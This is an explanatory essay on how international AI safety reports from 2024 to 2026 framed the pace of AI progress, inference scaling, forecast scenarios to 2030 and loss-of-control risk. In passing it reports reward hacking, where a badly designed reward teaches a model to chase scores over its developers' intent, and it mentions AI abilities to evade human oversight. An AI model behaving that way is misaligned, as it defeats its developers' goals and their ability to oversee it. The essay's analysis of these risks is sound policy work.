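Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also measured a smaller acceleration, 1.4x, when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

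A separate objection concerns the share METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it was below half, because METR did not give enough credit to the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI. If AI doubles the labour but research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, because the company has more ideas but must wait for compute to test them. If research compute also doubles, the pace of progress doubles.

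The two estimates partly measure different things. If AI gives a company's researchers more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them, so AI may indirectly cause some of the extra spending. The distinction still matters for policy because, on Tadepalli's account, a government could slow AI progress by limiting research compute, even if it could not stop companies from using AI to write code. Better data may narrow the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its compute.

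### Deliberate limits

By late 2026 the leading companies were also discussing whether to slow down on purpose. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced that the company would delay pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reported.

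Kaplan supported the aim but doubted that loss was the right measure. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, since GPT-4.5 predicted text better. Developers could also make their loss look worse and lose almost no revenue, because customers don't pay for low loss. A cap on pre-training alone could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

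## How the January 2025 report and later editions restated the possible futures

Ninety-six experts contributed to the UK government's January 2025 report, up from 75 for the May 2024 interim edition. They kept the sentence about "very positive and very negative outcomes" almost word for word, but followed it with a warning that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and make AI look like something that simply happens to people. The interim edition had followed it with the statement that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

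People can influence an outcome they cannot predict, though a reader who learns that almost anything could happen may well conclude that nobody can do much about it. The experts gave no more support than before for their claim that decisions determine the outcome, and they again declined to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development.

### A stronger claim about the pace

In the interim report, the experts said only that they disagreed about the pace of progress. The January 2025 report's headline finding was that progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. In its chapter on future capabilities, the experts added that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories".

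The new wording is a stronger claim because it rules out the possibility that experts disagree while one side has all the good evidence. "Support" here can only mean that some evidence favours each pace, because the same evidence cannot make all three likely.

The experts also changed their examples of what scaling might fail to fix. The interim summary used causal reasoning, with experts debating whether scaling had already brought progress on it. In the January summary, the examples are acting in the physical world and carrying out long tasks on a computer, and the debate is about whether scaling will overcome these limits. The experts had not declared causal reasoning solved, since it still appears among the sceptics' arguments in the body of the UK government's January report.

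The new examples are easier to test than causal reasoning, which researchers have to infer from answers the model may have memorised. With a computer task, they can time how long a person takes and then check whether an AI agent finishes it. Success would not settle the older argument, because a sceptic could accept that an agent can do a day's programming and still doubt that it understands cause and effect.

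### When severe harm might arrive

According to the interim summary, researchers debated how likely the severe risks were. The January 2025 report added estimates of when they might occur. Some experts thought that risks such as mass job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

Opinion on loss of control still ranged from implausible to likely, but the question was now whether it would happen "within the next several years". The definition had also changed to require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes a lapse that engineers know how to reverse. Researchers had seen modest advances in abilities that such a scenario would probably need, including programming, breaking into computer systems and finding ways to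 evade human oversight.

The evidence on biological weapons had changed more since May 2024, when it was weak. The January 2025 report cited experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from low to medium.

### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report calls a problem that fast and unpredictable progress creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if a government waits for strong evidence, a new AI ability may appear suddenly and leave society unprepared, or make the harm impossible to prevent.

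Companies and governments were working on two partial solutions. Under one, developers must add specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Under the other, they must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. If nobody has run the relevant test, the release can go ahead under the first approach but not the second.

Later groups kept the idea but stressed different parts of it. The second full International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, mentioned only the risk of waiting in its summary, which is that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

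How serious each mistake is depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A legislature can repeal a pointless reporting rule, but nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the measure is easy to reverse and the harm it is meant to prevent would be hard to reverse.

### How inference scaling works

The main technical news in the January report was inference scaling. A standard language model begins its answer at once and writes it token by token. With inference scaling, the model first uses extra compute to write a long "chain of thought", in which it splits the problem into steps and sometimes drops one approach for another. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so later steps can build on earlier results without any change to the model's parameters.

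A longer chain of thought helps only if the model uses it well. OpenAI's o1 improved largely by learning which lines of reasoning had succeeded and which had failed in its own chains of thought.

Models improved clearly on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People without doctoral-level expertise in the subject cannot answer them correctly even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than random guessing, and GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 70%, which matched experts with a PhD in the relevant subject. The January 2025 report attributed part of this last increase to o1-preview's chain of thought.

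Two studies found that capabilities grew roughly with the logarithm of the compute used at inference. As a formula:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the compute used per problem, while a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. Suppose a model scores 50% with one unit of compute and b is 10. It would score 60% with 10 units, 70% with 100 and 80% with 1,000. The first ten-point gain takes nine extra units and the third takes 900. The pattern has to break down before the score reaches 100%. Until then, a developer can get better answers without training a new model, but each gain takes much more compute than the last.

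Extra compute did not remove every weakness. When researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%. Two studies also found that errors increased with the number of reasoning steps faster than they would if every step had the same chance of error. Even with a constant 1% chance of error per step, a system would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

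### Bengio's note on o3

Writing of the January report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a newer model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them. The model did much better than any before it on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio admitted he had thought the abstract reasoning result was out of reach, even though he had co-written the paper that the interim report cited for the optimists' view.

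Bengio suggested that inference scaling might help overcome earlier limitations and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that researchers were reducing the cost of inference scaling. He was more cautious about what o3 could do outside tests because there was no public information about how it handled open-ended tasks. Daggers beside the findings on the pace of progress and the evidence dilemma refer readers to his note. Within weeks of the end of writing, the evidence had shifted towards the faster end of the range.

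### Was it scaling or a breakthrough?

Both sides of the 2024 dispute could cite inference scaling as evidence. It uses more compute to improve results, and the gains follow a regular curve, as the optimists would expect. The January experts called it a new type of scaling. But it depended on a new way of training, which *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) described as a notable departure from teaching models to predict the next word. That working paper was written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy.

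The interim report drew no clear line between a refinement and a breakthrough, so its wording can't settle which one o1 was. Readers could call o1 a refinement because researchers were already prompting models to work step by step and training them with rewards, or a breakthrough because of the jump in results.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that recent gains had come more from new training techniques and greater use of compute at inference than from larger models. This evidence weakens the strongest version of each view, because larger models alone don't explain the progress, and it happened without a replacement for deep learning.

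Researchers also disagree about whether these models truly reason. One study in the Key Update found that the models failed on problems above a certain level of complexity even with enough compute, and another found that scores could fall by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. However, Hobbs and colleagues cited research on models' internal workings which found that models form abstract concepts and use them to make predictions. Hobbs and colleagues also noted that gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pre-training.

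### A range that excludes almost nothing

The January 2025 report's forecast, which runs from "slow" to "extremely rapid" progress, is very hard to prove wrong because it could cover both a 2025 in which models barely improved and one in which AI took over most research. The report again defines neither term and gives no likelihood for either.

The range was also planning advice, as the experts wrote that policymakers would need to account for all three paces to make timely decisions. A government that expects slow progress might take three years to draft safety rules, and one that expects extremely rapid progress might rush out rules for abilities that never appear. The range is a good reason to avoid both mistakes. But a government with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend preparing for each pace, and for that it needs probabilities, or at least signs of which pace AI is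 following.

The October 2025 Key Update helped with the second need by measuring recent progress. Bengio explained that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. At a 50% success rate, the best AI agents could complete software and reasoning tasks that take people more than two hours, up from 18 minutes about a year earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score had risen from almost zero at the start of 2024 to over 60%.

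Bengio and colleagues also explained why such scores can mislead. Some models' output matched up to 35% of the SWE-bench material word for word, a sign that they had memorised it. On a programming test designed to limit this problem, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Success rates on realistic workplace tasks were still low.

### Four scenarios for 2030

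The February 2026 report went further and described what different rates of progress would look like. Bengio and colleagues used four scenarios that the OECD had developed with them. Hobbs and colleagues based the scenarios on published research, interviews with experts and past trends, using information available up to October 2025.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical comparison |
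|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does many tasks that take people hours, but still makes things up and needs detailed prompts and checking | Larger training runs stop paying off, investment falls or no major new methods appear | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and complete clearly defined tasks lasting hours or days | Scaling and new methods still help, but less than before | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
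| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer under high-level direction | Compute, data and methods keep improving without hitting major limits | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals independently, though robots still mostly lag behind people | Major new methods appear and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

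The low end of this range is now a halt in progress, whereas the experts' slowest case in January 2025 was slow progress. The scenarios are also much more specific. The first assumes that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles once more, to tasks that take people about four hours, and then stops growing. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than before, and AI reaches two-day tasks by mid-2030. Each scenario has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as "Digital-Only AI".

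Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. They judged that the evidence could not rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted agreed. Bengio and colleagues likewise found little expert consensus on which path was most likely, and said it was essential to make contingency plans for several scenarios.

They did cite odds for something close to the fourth scenario. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These estimates concern the speed of progress, not whether AI will match people at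 cognitive tasks by 2030.

The scenarios are specific enough for events to contradict them, and the first is already wrong as written. In it, AI in 2030 closely resembles the systems of 2025, doing some university-level mathematics but struggling with new problems. AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic and Lance Fortnow described in October 2026, went far beyond that, as did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge completed with Claude in November. In February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, most experts had agreed that AI could not solve mathematical problems requiring novel insight. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

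Forecasts of test scores became outdated even sooner. Experts had given AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88% in 2026 on the test's first three tiers. Robotics has progressed more slowly, and the home robots of 2026 fit the first two scenarios better than the last two.

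The OECD scenarios describe what AI can do, but not whether societies will be better or worse off. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers more of the effects on society. Its five scenarios are grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated, and they also consider how widely people use AI, what happens to jobs and how far countries cooperate.

### The UN panel's view

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described possible trajectories in stages. In the short term it expected larger models, wider use of reasoning models and early AI agents doing real-world tasks. The medium term would bring networks of agents, closer integration of AI with robots, and progress towards world models capable of causal reasoning. In the long term, agents would organise and improve themselves, and the technology would accelerate exponentially.

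The panel gave no dates or probabilities for these stages. It mentioned shortages of energy and good data as obstacles but described no path on which progress stops, so its outline is less useful than the OECD scenarios for planning for different futures. It also listed "established governance frameworks" among the medium-term developments, as if they would arrive along with the technology. That fits poorly with the January experts' warning against seeing AI as something that happens to people.

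The panel was more specific about the pace of recent progress, citing a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, going from half-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks would take four doublings, or 16 to 28 months.

The report also gave figures for the range of possible economic effects. In conservative forecasts, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. This could greatly benefit the owners of AI while badly hurting people who live on their wages. Economists, AI researchers and other forecasters in a large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather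 than about whether AI would advance.

The panel returned to the most severe risk in September 2026 with a brief on loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable.
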